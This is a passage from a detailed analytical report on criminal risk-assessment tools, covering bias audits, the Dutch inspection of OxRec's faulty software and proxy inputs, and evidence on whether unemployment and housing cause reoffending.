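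The agreement may also be higher than in other settings. Singh and Castillo kept only formulas in which a worse answer never lowers the score and error rates were similar across age, sex and nationality groups. Earlier studies, including some of COMPAS data, found more disagreement among formulas chosen for accuracy alone.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the formulas produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the individual. Compared with using one of their simple formulas alone, this cut the false-alarm rate from 43% to 28% but raised the rate of missed reoffenders from 17% to 31%. Among people released in 2019, it would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people and missed about 75 more reoffenders. This trade-off looks better if a flag leads to denial of parole than if it leads to a place on a training course.

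Better scores would not prevent misuse. Singh and Castillo mention press reports of cases in which prosecutors opposing release cited a high RisCanvi score even though staff had lowered it and given their reasons.

### Comparing the audits

The table covers the audits that tested predictions, and adds the Canadian Auditor General's because it examined what happened after scoring.

| Tool and auditor | Evidence | Needs or totals? | Main result |
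|---|---|---|---|
| PCRA, Skeem and Lowenkamp | 33,074 matched people under federal supervision | Both | Similar prediction by race; 28% of the score gap came from work and schooling |
| LSI-R, two American studies | Accuracy by race | Totals | Nearly equal strength of prediction; no formal test of what a score means |
| COMPAS, ProPublica and its critics | Defendants in Broward County | Totals | Unequal error rates, similar meaning of scores |
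| PATTERN, National Institute of Justice | 40,293 people released from federal prison | Totals tested; items listed by race | Same score, different risks; direction varies by group and outcome |
| Level of Service tools, Wilson and Gutierrez | Meta-analysis of Indigenous and other people | Both | Valid for Indigenous people but less accurate |
| Canadian security scale, Auditor General | Federal prison placements | Neither; examined placements and overrides | More upward overrides for Indigenous prisoners |
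| OASys, Ministry of Justice | Reoffending by ethnic group | Totals | Less accurate ranking for minority groups |
| RisCanvi, Singh and Castillo | 17,542 releases in Catalonia | Totals | Missed 84% of reoffenders; alternative formulas mostly agreed |

The tools predict reoffending within each racial group, so their scores are not merely measures of race. But PATTERN, although validated, does not treat all groups alike. Relative to white men, it overstates the general risk of Black men and understates that of Native American men, so a single correction for "minorities" would reduce the error for one group and increase it for the other.

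In audits that reported average scores by race, Black people usually scored higher. Criminal history seems to contribute more to this gap than needs do, but the evidence for that comes mainly from the PCRA, and the pattern may not hold for tools that give needs more weight.

### What the audits do not test

Skeem and Lowenkamp argue for judging a tool by its total score, because errors on individual items can cancel out. This is reasonable if officials use only the total. If an employment item overstates Black people's risk by three points and a drug item understates it by three, the total will be right, and a judge who sees only the total will not be misled.

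A probation officer working under RNR also uses the separate needs to choose services. In this example, the officer would send some Black clients to job training they did not need and overlook drug problems they had. Errors that cancel out in the prediction can therefore still harm clients through the case plan. Judges may also see more than the total score. In *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, Karp (2023) infers from public court documents that risk reports typically give the overall score, a score for each category and at most a few details. She calls for developers to publish how individual items perform, although her main concern is items on attitudes and friends.

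None of the audits in the table traced an entry about a job, a diagnosis or a tenancy back to the person who made the decision. The closest they came was examining the agencies' own conduct, including PATTERN's waiting lists, the Canadian overrides and how a Dutch agency ran OxRec. Even an audit of every item would start from the completed form. It could show that "currently unemployed" predicts rearrest equally well for two groups, but not whether an employer fired one man for theft and another for his accent.

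One reason is that auditors use the data they can get. The Quebec records used by Lussier and colleagues show each man's employment points, but not which employer's decision led to them. Access is also a problem. The auditors with the best data, such as the Justice Department and the Ministry of Justice, were examining tools they run themselves, while Eticas was independent but had to work from outside.

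An agency could start with a small audit that needs no new statistical method. It could draw 200 forms that record a job loss, an eviction or a diagnosis, trace each entry to the document or person it came from, and note who made the decision and what reason they gave. Some employers would not answer, and others would make their decisions sound better than they were. The agency would still learn how often it can identify the source of the needs it scores.

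## What did the Dutch inspection of OxRec find?

The Inspectorate of Justice and Security concluded in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, published on 12 February 2026, that the Dutch probation services had used OxRec incorrectly since they introduced it in 2018. It found faults in the software, two missing questions, and answers that no longer meant what they had meant in Sweden. It also warned that using neighbourhood and income as inputs could lead to discrimination against people with a migration background. The services stopped using the tool on the day the report came out.

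### From Swedish prisons to Dutch courts

OxRec's weights are based on data about people who left Swedish prisons in the 2000s. In 2023 and 2024, Dutch probation staff used the tool about 43,500 times a year on prisoners, people serving other sentences and suspects who had not yet been convicted. The developers had tested it on Dutch data before the services adopted it. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* covers 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 other people, all with at least one conviction. We therefore can't tell from either country's sample how well OxRec works for a suspect with no previous convictions.

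OxRec ranked people less well in the Netherlands than in the original Swedish study. Its AUC for violent reoffending was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 among Dutch prisoners, which the Inspectorate classes as a fall from "reasonable" to "limited". An AUC of 0.68 is still respectable for the field. The validation team cites a review of American research in which the LSI-R had an AUC of 0.63 across four field studies. The team also warned that OxRec estimates risk at a single moment and cannot monitor it in the community. Dutch staff used the tool in supervision cases as well as in advice to courts. Using it once at the start of supervision might be consistent with that warning, but using it repeatedly would not.

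A probation worker first collects information on work, housing, money and other matters for the RISc, then fills in OxRec and sees the result. The software immediately prompts the worker for a final judgement. It also copies the percentage and the risk band into the advisory report. The inspectors found OxRec estimates in 97 published court judgments, all for general reoffending.

Workers' final judgements matched OxRec's band in 78% of cases. This figure does not measure how often they deferred to the tool, because workers and OxRec rely on many of the same facts. Losing a job raises a client's assessed risk on both the RISc and OxRec, so the two will often agree even if the worker ignores OxRec's score.

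Other evidence suggests that the score did influence staff. They heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. Of the five workers the inspectors interviewed, some gave OxRec as much weight as their own estimate or let it settle doubtful cases, though some also said they could certainly depart from it. An earlier study at VU Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and criminal history influenced the final judgement more than anything else. Workers could not see the factors' weights, so they could not tell whether a high score came mainly from past violence or from a missing pay slip.

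### Answers with a new meaning

Dutch definitions differed from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13 inputs. The Inspectorate cites a comparison that the developers published with their 2019 validation study, so the services could have known about the problem for years.

Dutch practice counts voluntary work and childcare as employment, while the Swedish definition required paid work. The kitchen porter who helps at a food bank would therefore avoid the increase in risk score for unemployment under the Dutch practice. Critics of the tools might welcome this, because it reduces the effect of the manager's decision.

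But the Swedish weight compares people in paid work with everyone else, including volunteers and parents at home. If Dutch volunteers reoffend as often as other people without paid work, the formula underestimates their risk. The Dutch "unemployed" group excludes volunteers and parents at home, so it could also have a higher risk than the Swedish group, in which case the weight is too small for it. The Swedish data are not enough to determine whether either problem exists.

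The education categories fit even less well. Only 6% of the Swedish prisoners were in the top category, compared with 42% of the Dutch prisoners, so a weight that described a small and unusual group in Sweden applied to a large share of the Dutch prisoners. The validation team attributed such differences to how the two datasets defined schooling, and wrote that the education and neighbourhood items would need modification in other countries.

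The validation team used "drinking a lot" in place of a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder. It regarded this as a stopgap and recommended more precise definitions for using OxRec in practice. It also said that another Dutch study with better-matched definitions was under way. In 2025 the inspectors found that the services did not periodically revalidate the tool.

Recalibration could not fix these mismatches, because it adjusted everyone's total in the same way. The average score can be correct even if volunteers' scores are too low and heavy drinkers' scores are too high.

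### The two missing questions

The original OxRec had 15 inputs. The Dutch version leaves out severe mental disorder, such as psychosis, because the validation team had no data on it. The formula treats every client as free of such a disorder, and a worker who knows otherwise cannot enter it. In the Swedish sample, 3% of prisoners had one, and it raised their estimated risk. Dutch clients with psychosis therefore get too low a score by the tool's own standard. The notes to the Dutch formulas list this omission only for violent reoffending, so it probably does not affect the general score. A psychiatrist's diagnosis can still raise the score through a separate question about mental health problems of any kind.

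The services left out migration background for a different reason. Sorting people directly by ethnicity would have breached Article 1 of the Dutch constitution. The formula gives everyone 30.75% of the migration weight in place of an individual answer.

This subtracts a little from everyone's score, because the migration weight is negative. In the original Swedish model, only migrants received the reduction, which was smaller for violence (−0.0348) than for any reoffending (−0.1275). Under the Dutch arrangement, migrants lose more than two-thirds of that reduction, and everyone else receives a small one.

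The effect is modest. With the full weight, the Dutch formula raises a 40% risk of any reoffending to 42% for a released prisoner with a migration background and lowers it to 39% for one without. A prisoner with a migration background whose risk was 48% moves to just over 50%, which puts him in the high band. For violence the change is negligible, from 20% to 20.3%.

A step meant to prevent discrimination therefore raised migrants' scores compared with the original model. No one knows whether it made those scores less accurate, because the Dutch validation data did not include migration background. Without it, the researchers could not check whether the Swedish difference also existed in the Netherlands, or whether the scores were calibrated for migrants.

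The Inspectorate accepts that an agency can have good reasons to drop a question, but objects to how the services did it. Filling in one value for everyone can work for predicting how many people in a population will reoffend. It misstates the risk of individuals, because each person either is or is not a migrant, and the services scored everyone as 30.75% migrant. The services could have had all the weights re-estimated without the two questions, either during the validation or later, using the data they had collected since 2018. This would also have let the weights for neighbourhood and income change.

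### Faults in the software

The code contained three further faults, all dating from 2018. The most serious was that the software applied the formula for prisoners to people who had not been in prison, and vice versa. People who have not been in prison reoffend less, so the swap raised their scores and lowered those of prisoners.

For a person on probation with a correct estimate of 28%, the prisoners' formula would turn the same answers into 35%, moving the person from low to medium risk. The actual two-year rate of any reoffending among non-prisoners in the validation study was also 28%. In the other direction, a prisoner with a correct estimate of 54% would get 43% and drop from high to medium risk.

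The software also treated anyone held for less than six months as a non-prisoner. Because of the swap, these people got the prisoners' formula, so the two mistakes cancelled out.

The third fault was a wrong weight for drug misuse in the general score, 0.512 instead of 0.571. This matters much less. In the earlier example, recording a drug problem raised a man's risk from 40% to 57%. With the wrong weight, it would have risen to 55%, still in the high band.

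### What the 21% measures

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectors listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated each score twice, once with the correct formula and weights and once as the services' software did, with its faults and the two missing questions.

| Result of the simulation | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk band | 78.8% | 94.2% |
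| Band too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Band too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average understatement, where risk was too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overstatement, where risk was too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

For general reoffending, about 21% of the combinations get a wrong band. This is not a share of people, because each combination counts once, whether it describes thousands of clients or none. For example, half of the combinations describe women, who made up 6% of the prisoners and 12% of the non-prisoners in the validation study. Presumably half of the combinations also include a severe mental disorder.

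The simulation may even be misleading about the direction of the errors. In the validation sample, the swap would not have affected the 6,938 prisoners who had served less than six months. It would have lowered the scores of the 1,962 prisoners who had served longer and raised those of all 6,329 non-prisoners. On its own, the swap would have overstated the risk of about three times as many people as it understated. The wrong drug weight has the opposite effect, and today's clients may differ from those of 2011 and 2012. Still, it is quite possible that OxRec put real people in too high a band more often than in too low a band.

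The Inspectorate says it did not investigate in which cases the band was actually wrong. The exchange in parliament left out this qualification. One member asked how many violent offenders were back on the streets early because of the faulty algorithms, and the government's answer repeated that OxRec would have reached a different band in about 21% of "cases".

The simulation also leaves out the changed definitions, because it starts from the answers on the form. If the worker enters a volunteer as "employed", both calculations treat the volunteer as employed. The best-known number from the inspection therefore does not measure the errors staff make when they turn an employer's or a clinician's decision into an answer.

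If the services still have the answers they have entered since 2018, they should be able to produce a better figure by running the correct formula on them and counting how many people change band. This would not show whether workers would have given different advice. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry's letter to parliament about the inspection, rightly argues that nobody can establish that afterwards, because nobody can reconstruct a human judgement.

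### Neighbourhood and income

In 2020 Gijs van Dijck had already warned in a Dutch law journal that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. Some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background, so a person's neighbourhood can be a clue to their ethnicity even if the form doesn't record it.

The probation service replied that the Dutch version contained no questions about ethnicity. The minister responsible told parliament that the score selected people by socioeconomic status and not by race, ethnicity, religion or origin. Neither reply addresses Van Dijck's objection that one characteristic can stand in for another. The inspectors note that neither the service nor the minister explained why socioeconomic status could not stand in for ethnicity.

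The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights lists neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its framework, an agency that wants to use such an input in a risk profile must show that the input makes the tool substantially better and that no reasonable alternative exists. It must also keep monitoring quality, and the use must be proportionate, with benefits that outweigh the harm to individuals and society. The Inspectorate found that the services had not met these conditions. No one had compared the tool's accuracy with and without the two inputs. The Inspectorate concluded that the discrimination ban prohibits the services from using OxRec.

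The service had said in its defence that the neighbourhood score changed the estimated risk by only 0% to 2% on average. The inspectors point out that, if so, the score can hardly make the predictions substantially better. The effect of removing income is unknown. Dropping the migration question seems to have changed migrants' general scores by about as much as a good or bad neighbourhood does.

This part of the inspection showed that the services took a legal risk without justifying it. The inspectors did not compare scores or outcomes by origin, so they did not establish that OxRec overstated the risk of people with a migration background. That comparison would require linking the scores to data on origin, which is deliberately excluded from the tool.

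In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)*, Coenradie and Van Bruggen (2026) debated what should happen to the two inputs. Coenradie, a member of parliament, asked whether it was responsible to delete proven risk factors for fear of "alleged discrimination". Van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, agreed that neighbourhood, income and education are linked to reoffending and that ignoring them could make the estimates less realistic. Van Bruggen added that treating people differently based on neighbourhood and income can be justified under strict conditions, and that the services would remove an input only if it led to unjustified differences.

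This states the rule correctly, and Coenradie is right that a link with ethnicity does not make an input useless for prediction. But the framework requires the agency to show that an input is justified in order to use it, and the services had used both inputs for more than seven years without doing so.

### Is OxRec an AI system?

The Inspectorate and the probation services also disagree about whether the European Union's AI Act covers OxRec. The Act treats systems that assess a person's risk of offending as high-risk and sets requirements for their data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Such checks might have caught the swapped formulas and the changed definitions. Most of these requirements apply to systems already in use, such as OxRec, from 2 August 2030.

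The services argued that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning. Its weights are the same as in 2016. The Inspectorate replied that, under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) agree with the Inspectorate on this in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* and note that most machine-learning systems now in use also stop learning before deployment.

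It is harder to say whether OxRec "infers" how to produce its predictions, as the definition requires. The Inspectorate says that it does, because the developers derived the weights from records of Swedish prisoners whose later convictions they knew, which is how supervised machine learning works. But statisticians have used the method, Cox regression, since the 1970s without calling it AI. The researchers choose the inputs and decide how they combine, and the calculation supplies only the weights. A neural network can also find combinations that nobody specified, for example that young suspects with many convictions form a separate risk group.

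Bijlsma and colleagues doubt that this difference settles the question. Spam filters often use an algorithm that also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists generally call it machine learning. In their view, classical statistics differs from machine learning mainly in purpose. Classical statistics is used to test hypotheses and explain relationships, while machine learning is used to predict new cases, which is also OxRec's purpose.

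Bijlsma and colleagues still consider a narrower reading of the Act defensible. The European Commission's guidelines, on which the Inspectorate relies, are not binding. A broad reading could cover a great deal of ordinary statistics in education, lending and medicine, while a narrow one could exclude a score that affects people's liberty, in a field that the Act expressly classifies as high-risk. They leave the choice to the EU's Court of Justice.

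They are less convinced by the Inspectorate's distinction between OxRec and three tools for sexual offenders, including the Static-99R. According to the Inspectorate, these three tools are not AI because people devised their scoring rules. But their developers also relied on statistical research, and the exception for human-made rules seems to concern simple operations such as sorting a customer database. On the other hand, an assessor can fill in some risk tools on paper, and a paper form is not the "machine-based system" that the definition requires.

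The Act also bans systems that predict crime *solely* by profiling a person. The ban does not cover OxRec because a probation worker makes the final assessment. This exemption depends on workers actually using their own judgement, which is harder when their training compares that judgement to a coin toss. The ban on discrimination and the EU's data protection rules apply whether or not OxRec counts as AI. The inspectors found that the services had never done the privacy assessment that the data protection rules require for such a tool.

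### The pause

The Inspectorate told the boards of the probation services about its first findings in July 2025. The services repaired the swapped formulas that autumn and kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026. At the usual rate, staff would have filled it in about 25,000 times in those seven months. Van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, attributed the delay to the need to agree new working methods with a large staff. This is a reasonable argument for not stopping overnight, but it does less to explain why courts kept receiving percentages that the services had reason to think were wrong.

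The government calls the measure a pause. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the services intend to bring OxRec back once they have checked all the software and made the other improvements, because a properly used tool makes advice more efficient and consistent. They are also investigating whether using neighbourhood and income is discriminatory. Van Bruggen promised parliament a progress report in the autumn of 2026. As of early December, the services do not appear to have announced the tool's return.

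In the meantime, probation workers estimate the risk themselves from the RISc, and a colleague checks the result. The form still covers work, housing and debts, so decisions by employers and landlords can affect the advice a judge receives. They now do so through the worker's judgement, which has no published weights for an inspector to check.

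## Do these needs cause reoffending, and does punishment produce them?

A need can predict reoffending without causing it. Fazel and colleagues draw a comparison with the calculators doctors use for heart disease, in which age is a strong predictor but, in their view, not a cause. Unemployment would have to be a cause of reoffending for another job to lower the kitchen porter's risk, or for an employer who turned him away to have contributed to his next crime.

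Cause and effect can also run the other way, as in van Eijk's cycle of prison and joblessness.

### What would show a cause

Comparing people who have a need with people who don't is rarely enough to show that the need causes reoffending. In *Incremental Propensity Score Effects for Criminology*, Jacobs, McClean and colleagues (2023) studied 2,453 people on probation in San Francisco. Of those who were homeless when probation began, 76% were later rearrested, compared with 52% of those who had housing. But the homeless group also had higher COMPAS risk scores and was twice as likely to have a diagnosis of mental illness or addiction, so homelessness may explain only part of the gap.

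In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who gets a job or a flat, so the two groups should be alike in everything else. Natural experiments rely on an event outside people's control, such as a factory closing. Researchers can also compare the same person's months with work and months without. This rules out anything stable about the person, such as their upbringing, but not other changes that happen at the same time. If a man stops drinking, finds a job a month later and then stays out of trouble, the reason may be that he stopped drinking, not that he found work.

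### Trials of jobs

In the late 1970s, the American experiment National Supported Work offered subsidised jobs by lottery to people with poor job prospects, including former prisoners and drug users. Its evaluators found no clear lasting effect on arrests among former prisoners as a whole. In 2000, the sociologist Christopher Uggen reanalysed data on more than 3,000 participants with criminal records. Those aged 27 or older reported less crime and fewer arrests if they had been offered work, but the offer had little effect on those in their teens and early twenties. Uggen and Shannon (2014) found that heavy drug users in the experiment who were offered work had about 46% fewer arrests for robbery and burglary. A job seems to have reduced crime in this group even though their use of heroin and cocaine, another criminogenic need, did not fall.

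The Center for Employment Opportunities in New York gives people leaving prison temporary minimum-wage work, then helps them look for a permanent job. Redcross and colleagues (2012) evaluated it for the research organisation MDRC in a randomised trial that followed 977 people for three years. Employment rose sharply at first, but the gain faded as the temporary jobs ended. Among people who joined within three months of leaving prison, the programme reduced arrests, convictions and returns to custody by 16% to 22%. People who joined later benefited little. A wage and a routine in the first weeks after release may matter more than employment in general, but this result depends on one subgroup and needs to be replicated.

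MDRC tried to repeat an earlier result by testing similar temporary jobs with more than 1,800 men in Chicago, Detroit, Milwaukee and St Paul, and found no consistent effect on reoffending. Visher and colleagues (2005) had already combined eight randomised trials of employment programmes for people with criminal records and found no significant effect on rearrest.

These null results are weaker evidence against a causal effect than they look, because a job programme changes employment for only some of its participants. Suppose a programme raises the share in work from 40% to 60%, and having a job cuts the chance of reoffending by ten percentage points. The programme would then reduce reoffending by only two points, say from 50% to 48%. Researchers would need nearly 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. The trials make it unlikely that a temporary, low-paid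 job transforms most people's prospects, but they can't rule out a modest effect of work itself.

### Losing a job and finding one

Mass layoffs are closer to what critics have in mind, since an employer makes the decision for reasons that have little to do with the workers' conduct. Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022) linked Brazilian employment records to criminal cases and found that losing a job in a mass layoff raised the probability of committing a crime by 23% on average. The effect came entirely from young workers and those who had not been in the job long. Unemployment benefit offset the increase completely, but only until the payments ran out.

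The study covered workers in general, so the effect on people with convictions could be larger or smaller. Its finding is still hard to reconcile with the LSI-R item "reliance on social assistance". If benefits have the same effect on people under supervision, an assessor may be adding a point to a client's risk score for a payment that makes the client less likely to reoffend.

Evidence on finding work is less encouraging. Skardhamar and Savolainen (2014) examined the timing of offences among 783 Norwegian men with repeated convictions who later found jobs. Fewer than 2% were active offenders whose crimes fell sharply after they were hired. Most had stopped offending before they started work, and the job brought no further reduction. An officer who lowers such a man's score when he finds work is probably right that his risk has fallen, but wrong to think the job reduced it.

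The Brazilian and Norwegian results can both be true. Losing a wage may push some people into crime even if most people who find steady work have already given up crime.

### Housing

Jacobs and colleagues adjusted for factors such as risk scores and diagnoses, then estimated what would happen if everyone's odds of being homeless changed by the same factor. A housing policy could plausibly achieve this, but could not house everybody. They estimated that reducing homelessness by about 65% would cut the rearrest rate by 9%. The estimated effects of smaller reductions were smaller and could be due to chance, as could the separate estimates for different offences and for people with and without behavioural health problems.

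The earlier studies that Jacobs and colleagues review do not all agree about housing and reoffending. In Washington State, 22% of people in a housing programme for former prisoners had a new conviction, compared with 36% of a matched group, but the programme also provided other services. In Michigan, a study of 11,064 people on parole found that they were not significantly more likely to be rearrested while homeless than while living with their parents.

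Jacobs and colleagues knew of no true experiment on housing and reoffending, but Denver has run one. The city used a lottery to choose which frequently arrested homeless people would be offered supportive housing, meaning a subsidised flat with services. The Urban Institute reported in 2021 that this reduced police contacts by 34% and arrests by 40% over three years. Here too the housing came with services. The participants were also an extreme group, so the result is weaker evidence about someone like the porter, who is sleeping on his cousin's sofa.

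Housing might also reduce arrests without making anyone more law-abiding. Homeless people may have to sleep where sleeping is illegal, and they spend more time in view of the police. They also find it harder to keep documents safe and attend probation appointments. In an earlier analysis of the San Francisco data, periods of homelessness were associated with a 58% higher rate of rearrest for property crime and a 78% higher rate of revocation, but not with rearrest for violent or drug crimes. A landlord's decision to evict may therefore increase the risk of the outcome the tool predicts more than it increases the risk of violence.

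### When the score falls

Raynor's study of people on probation is one example of the evidence of change that McGuire and colleagues ask for. People whose scores rose had more reconvictions. In a much larger study, Cohen, Lowenkamp and VanBenschoten (2016) followed 64,716 people under US federal supervision. People whose PCRA risk fell between assessments generally had fewer later arrests than people who started at the same level and did not improve, and those whose risk rose had more. In New Zealand, Lloyd and colleagues (2020) found that officers' latest ratings predicted reoffending better than their first ones.

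This is good evidence for reassessing people. A probation service that relies on a two-year-old form is using worse information than it could. But it does not establish that the change in needs *caused* the change in offending, for the same reason that a man's new job may not explain why he didn't reoffend over the summer. In these studies, an officer who hears that a client has been seen with his old friends may also raise several ratings at once, including ratings for needs that have not changed. People who reoffend quickly may never have a second assessment, so the comparison leaves them out.

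A stronger test would be to treat a random subset of people with a particular need, then check whether the need fell first and reoffending afterwards. McGuire and colleagues concede that the proportion of randomised trials in this field "remains disappointingly low". They point out that courts and prisons often cannot withhold treatment from people convicted of serious offences for the sake of an experiment.

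### What an arrest does to attitudes and friends

*Criminogenic or Criminalized?* (Prins, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that hostile attitudes and criminal friends are the needs least shaped by institutions. It used the Pittsburgh data on 503 boys, whom researchers had recruited from the city's public schools before any arrest. At each survey, the boys reported what they thought of acts such as stealing, fighting and selling drugs, how often they did these things, and how many of their friends did.

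Boys who get arrested already differ from other boys, so Prins analysed the data in two ways. One method gave more weight to boys whose arrest, or lack of one, was surprising given their history. This made the arrested and unarrested groups similar in school performance, mental health, parents' convictions, neighbourhood and other measured respects. The other method, called fixed effects, compared each boy with himself before and after an arrest or conviction, which removes stable differences between boys, including unmeasured ones. Both arrests and convictions were followed by more antisocial attitudes, more antisocial behaviour and more delinquent friends. The effect was larger for arrests, according to Palo Alto University's *Criminogenic Risk Assessment*, which quotes the study. Prins suggests this is because being arrested is the more visceral experience.

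Neither method accounts for a sudden change that nobody recorded. If a boy joins a gang in June and police arrest him in August, the gang may explain both the arrest and his later attitudes. The sample also included only boys growing up in one city in the 1990s. Prins measured components of a risk score rather than scores from an actual tool, and he did not test whether arrests caused the boys to lose jobs or housing.

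Other research has similar findings. *Does contact with the justice system deter or promote future delinquency?* compared British twins, who share a family and much or all of their genes. Twins who had spent a night in custody, received an antisocial behaviour order or acquired a criminal record later misbehaved more than their twin siblings who had not. *Effects of differential contacts with the criminal legal system* found that any contact with the system seemed to increase young people's symptoms of mental ill-health in both the short and long term. If a clinician later diagnosed a disorder in one of these young people, the diagnosis could be correct, and OxRec would add points for it, even though the police had contributed to the symptoms.

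### Jail and later work

Detention before trial offers a better natural experiment, because courts in some cities assign bail cases to judges more or less at random and some judges are much stricter than others. Whether a defendant is detained can therefore depend on which judge hears the case. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, used these differences between judges to study defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. Detention made a conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. It also reduced later employment in the formal economy.

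The employment result is less certain than the conviction result. Dobbie (2021) reports an estimated fall of 9.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.7, and only 38% of detained defendants in the population had any formal earnings. The 95% interval therefore runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about two. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang's 2016 working paper called this evidence "suggestive", which seems the better description. Dobbie and Yang (2021) explain that the estimate applies to "marginal" defendants, about whom judges disagree. It reveals little about people whom nearly every judge would detain or release.

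If the estimate is right, about one in ten of these defendants is out of formal work because a judge detained him. In the invented regression formula, joblessness added ten percentage points to the score of the man with convictions and a drug problem, so detention would raise the average score of such men by about one percentage point through employment alone. The extra convictions would raise it further. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang think the convictions also explain part of the lost work, since employers avoid applicants with records.

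Their study found that detention had no net effect on future crime. This complicates the critics' account in one respect, since one might expect an increase if losing work leads to crime. However, the working paper found that detention reduced offending before trial, when the defendants were locked up, so offending may have risen afterwards even though the total did not change.

Prison does not always make people less employable, either. Bhuller and colleagues (2020) used the random assignment of judges in Norway and found that imprisonment *reduced* the share of people who reoffended within five years by 29 percentage points. The benefit came from people who had not been working before prison, who joined job programmes in greater numbers and were more likely to work later. People who had jobs before prison suffered lasting damage to their employment. The same sentence can therefore remove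 an employment need from one person's assessment and add one to another's, and in a country whose prisons offer less training, it may only do damage.

### One harsh decision after another

If punishment worsens some people's needs, a high score can help cause the next one. In his thesis *Compounding Injustice*, Laufer (2019) reports evidence from Philadelphia court records that incarceration increased later convictions. *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) models what might happen when agencies assess the same people repeatedly.

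The model works like drawing balls from an urn. It starts with one blue ball, for a high-risk decision, and one red ball, for a low-risk one. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds *k* more of the same colour. The number *k* represents how much each decision affects a person's life. Everyone starts with a 50% chance of a high-risk decision, but after one such decision the chance of a second is:

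(1 + k) / (2 + k)

That is 52% if *k* is 0.1, 67% if it is 1 and 92% if it is 10. People stay close to where they began when *k* is small, but when it is large, the luck of the first draw or two can leave some people almost always rated high risk and others, who started out identical, almost never.

Laufer reports that even a bias too small to detect in a single test can grow into visible differences between groups. But in the basic urn model, a group's average chance of a high-risk decision never changes, because rises in some people's chances balance falls in others'. If one group starts at 50% and another at 55%, they stay five points apart on average, although the second group's additional high-risk decisions add up over a lifetime. The gap can widen only if bias enters again at later assessments, as it could if employers discriminate each time a person looks for work.

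In his model, Laufer also assumes that a high-risk decision always makes the next one more likely. RNR's defenders believe such a decision can make the next one less likely, since a high score should bring intensive services that reduce the person's needs. Laufer says his results are theoretical. The real value of *k* is unknown, and for a well-run programme it might be negative.

*Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2023) describes how punishment can make a risk tool look accurate when it is validated. If a high score leads a judge to imprison someone, and prison leads him to reoffend, the prediction comes true. In the paper's example, decision-makers wrongly believe that men are more dangerous than women and so imprison more men. If prison increases crime, later data will show that being male predicts reoffending, even though it had no effect until the courts acted on the belief.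 Unemployment could get some of its predictive weight in the same way if judges have long been more willing to jail people without work.

The chain holds only if scores affect sentences, and courts may deny that they do. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge ruled out probation for Eric Loomis partly because COMPAS rated him high risk, but later said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that the court should have asked whether it would have passed the same sentence if the scores had been *low*. They do not want to abolish the tools, because a judge's private hunch can also be self-fulfilling and is much harder to study. They want developers to work out how much of the risk comes from the response to the score.

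### What the reviews disagree about

Prins and Reich (2021), in *Criminogenic risk assessment*, examined 39 meta-analyses and systematic reviews and concluded that researchers often overstate the evidence. They describe three unjustified inferences: that being criminalised by the state is a sign of a criminal nature, that a predictor is an explanation, and that changing a predictor will change behaviour. They also object to the statistics researchers use to measure predictive performance.

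Reviews favourable to RNR often examine whether its tools predict reoffending rather than whether the needs cause it. *Predicting General Recidivism* (French, 2021) combined 746 results from 263 studies covering more than a million people and supported the use of theory-based tools. This is strong evidence that the tools predict reoffending, which Prins and Reich do not deny in their last two objections.

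Evidence on treatment is more relevant to whether these needs cause reoffending. Fazel and colleagues cite an independent review of programmes that target needs, in which the odds ratio was 1.6 in favour of treatment (95% interval 1.1 to 2.3). If half of an untreated group reoffended, about 38% of a treated group would, with a plausible range of 30% to 48%. The largest estimate, 2.7, came from a review with ties to RNR's developers. Many of the underlying studies were not randomised, so people who were already motivated to change may have been more likely to get treatment.

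McGuire and colleagues reply by citing a review of 58 studies of cognitive-behavioural programmes, which reduced reoffending by about 25%. The results of the 19 randomised studies did not differ significantly from the rest. Prins and Reich's warning about intervention therefore seems too sweeping if it covers programmes that change how people think. But McGuire and colleagues acknowledge that other approaches, including employment training, do not yet have as much support. The causal evidence for RNR is thus strongest for thinking and attitudes, and weaker for work, the need where employers' decisions matter most.

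### What follows for each side

If joblessness causes crime, RNR's defenders are right to call it a need and spend money on it. They must then accept that an employer who rejects people because of their ethnicity helps cause the crime that follows, and that an agency could reduce risk by changing the employer's behaviour as well as the client's. Critics could also no longer dismiss the employment item as mere prejudice.

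If joblessness predicts reoffending without causing it, the employer may have wronged the man but has not made him more likely to offend. Job training will not reduce crime either, and "criminogenic need" is the wrong name for the item because it implies something worth treating. A developer could still keep the item as a predictor, but it would overstate the risk of people whom employers rejected for their names, as in the two-group example.

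The evidence suggests that work prevents crime for some people and follows a drop in offending for others, but the form scores unemployment the same way for both. Work seems to have prevented crime among older participants and heavy drug users in National Supported Work, and possibly among people just out of prison in New York. Most of the Norwegian men found work after their offending had fallen.

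## What happens when the needs are dropped, redefined or kept out of sentencing?

The simplest way to keep an employer's or a landlord's decision out of a risk score is to stop asking about work and housing. American courts have done this with some of the tools they use for pretrial release decisions, and researchers have measured some of the results. There is much less evidence about the alternatives, which are to record needs more carefully, to use them only to plan services, or to measure what local institutions provide.

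### Deleting the questions

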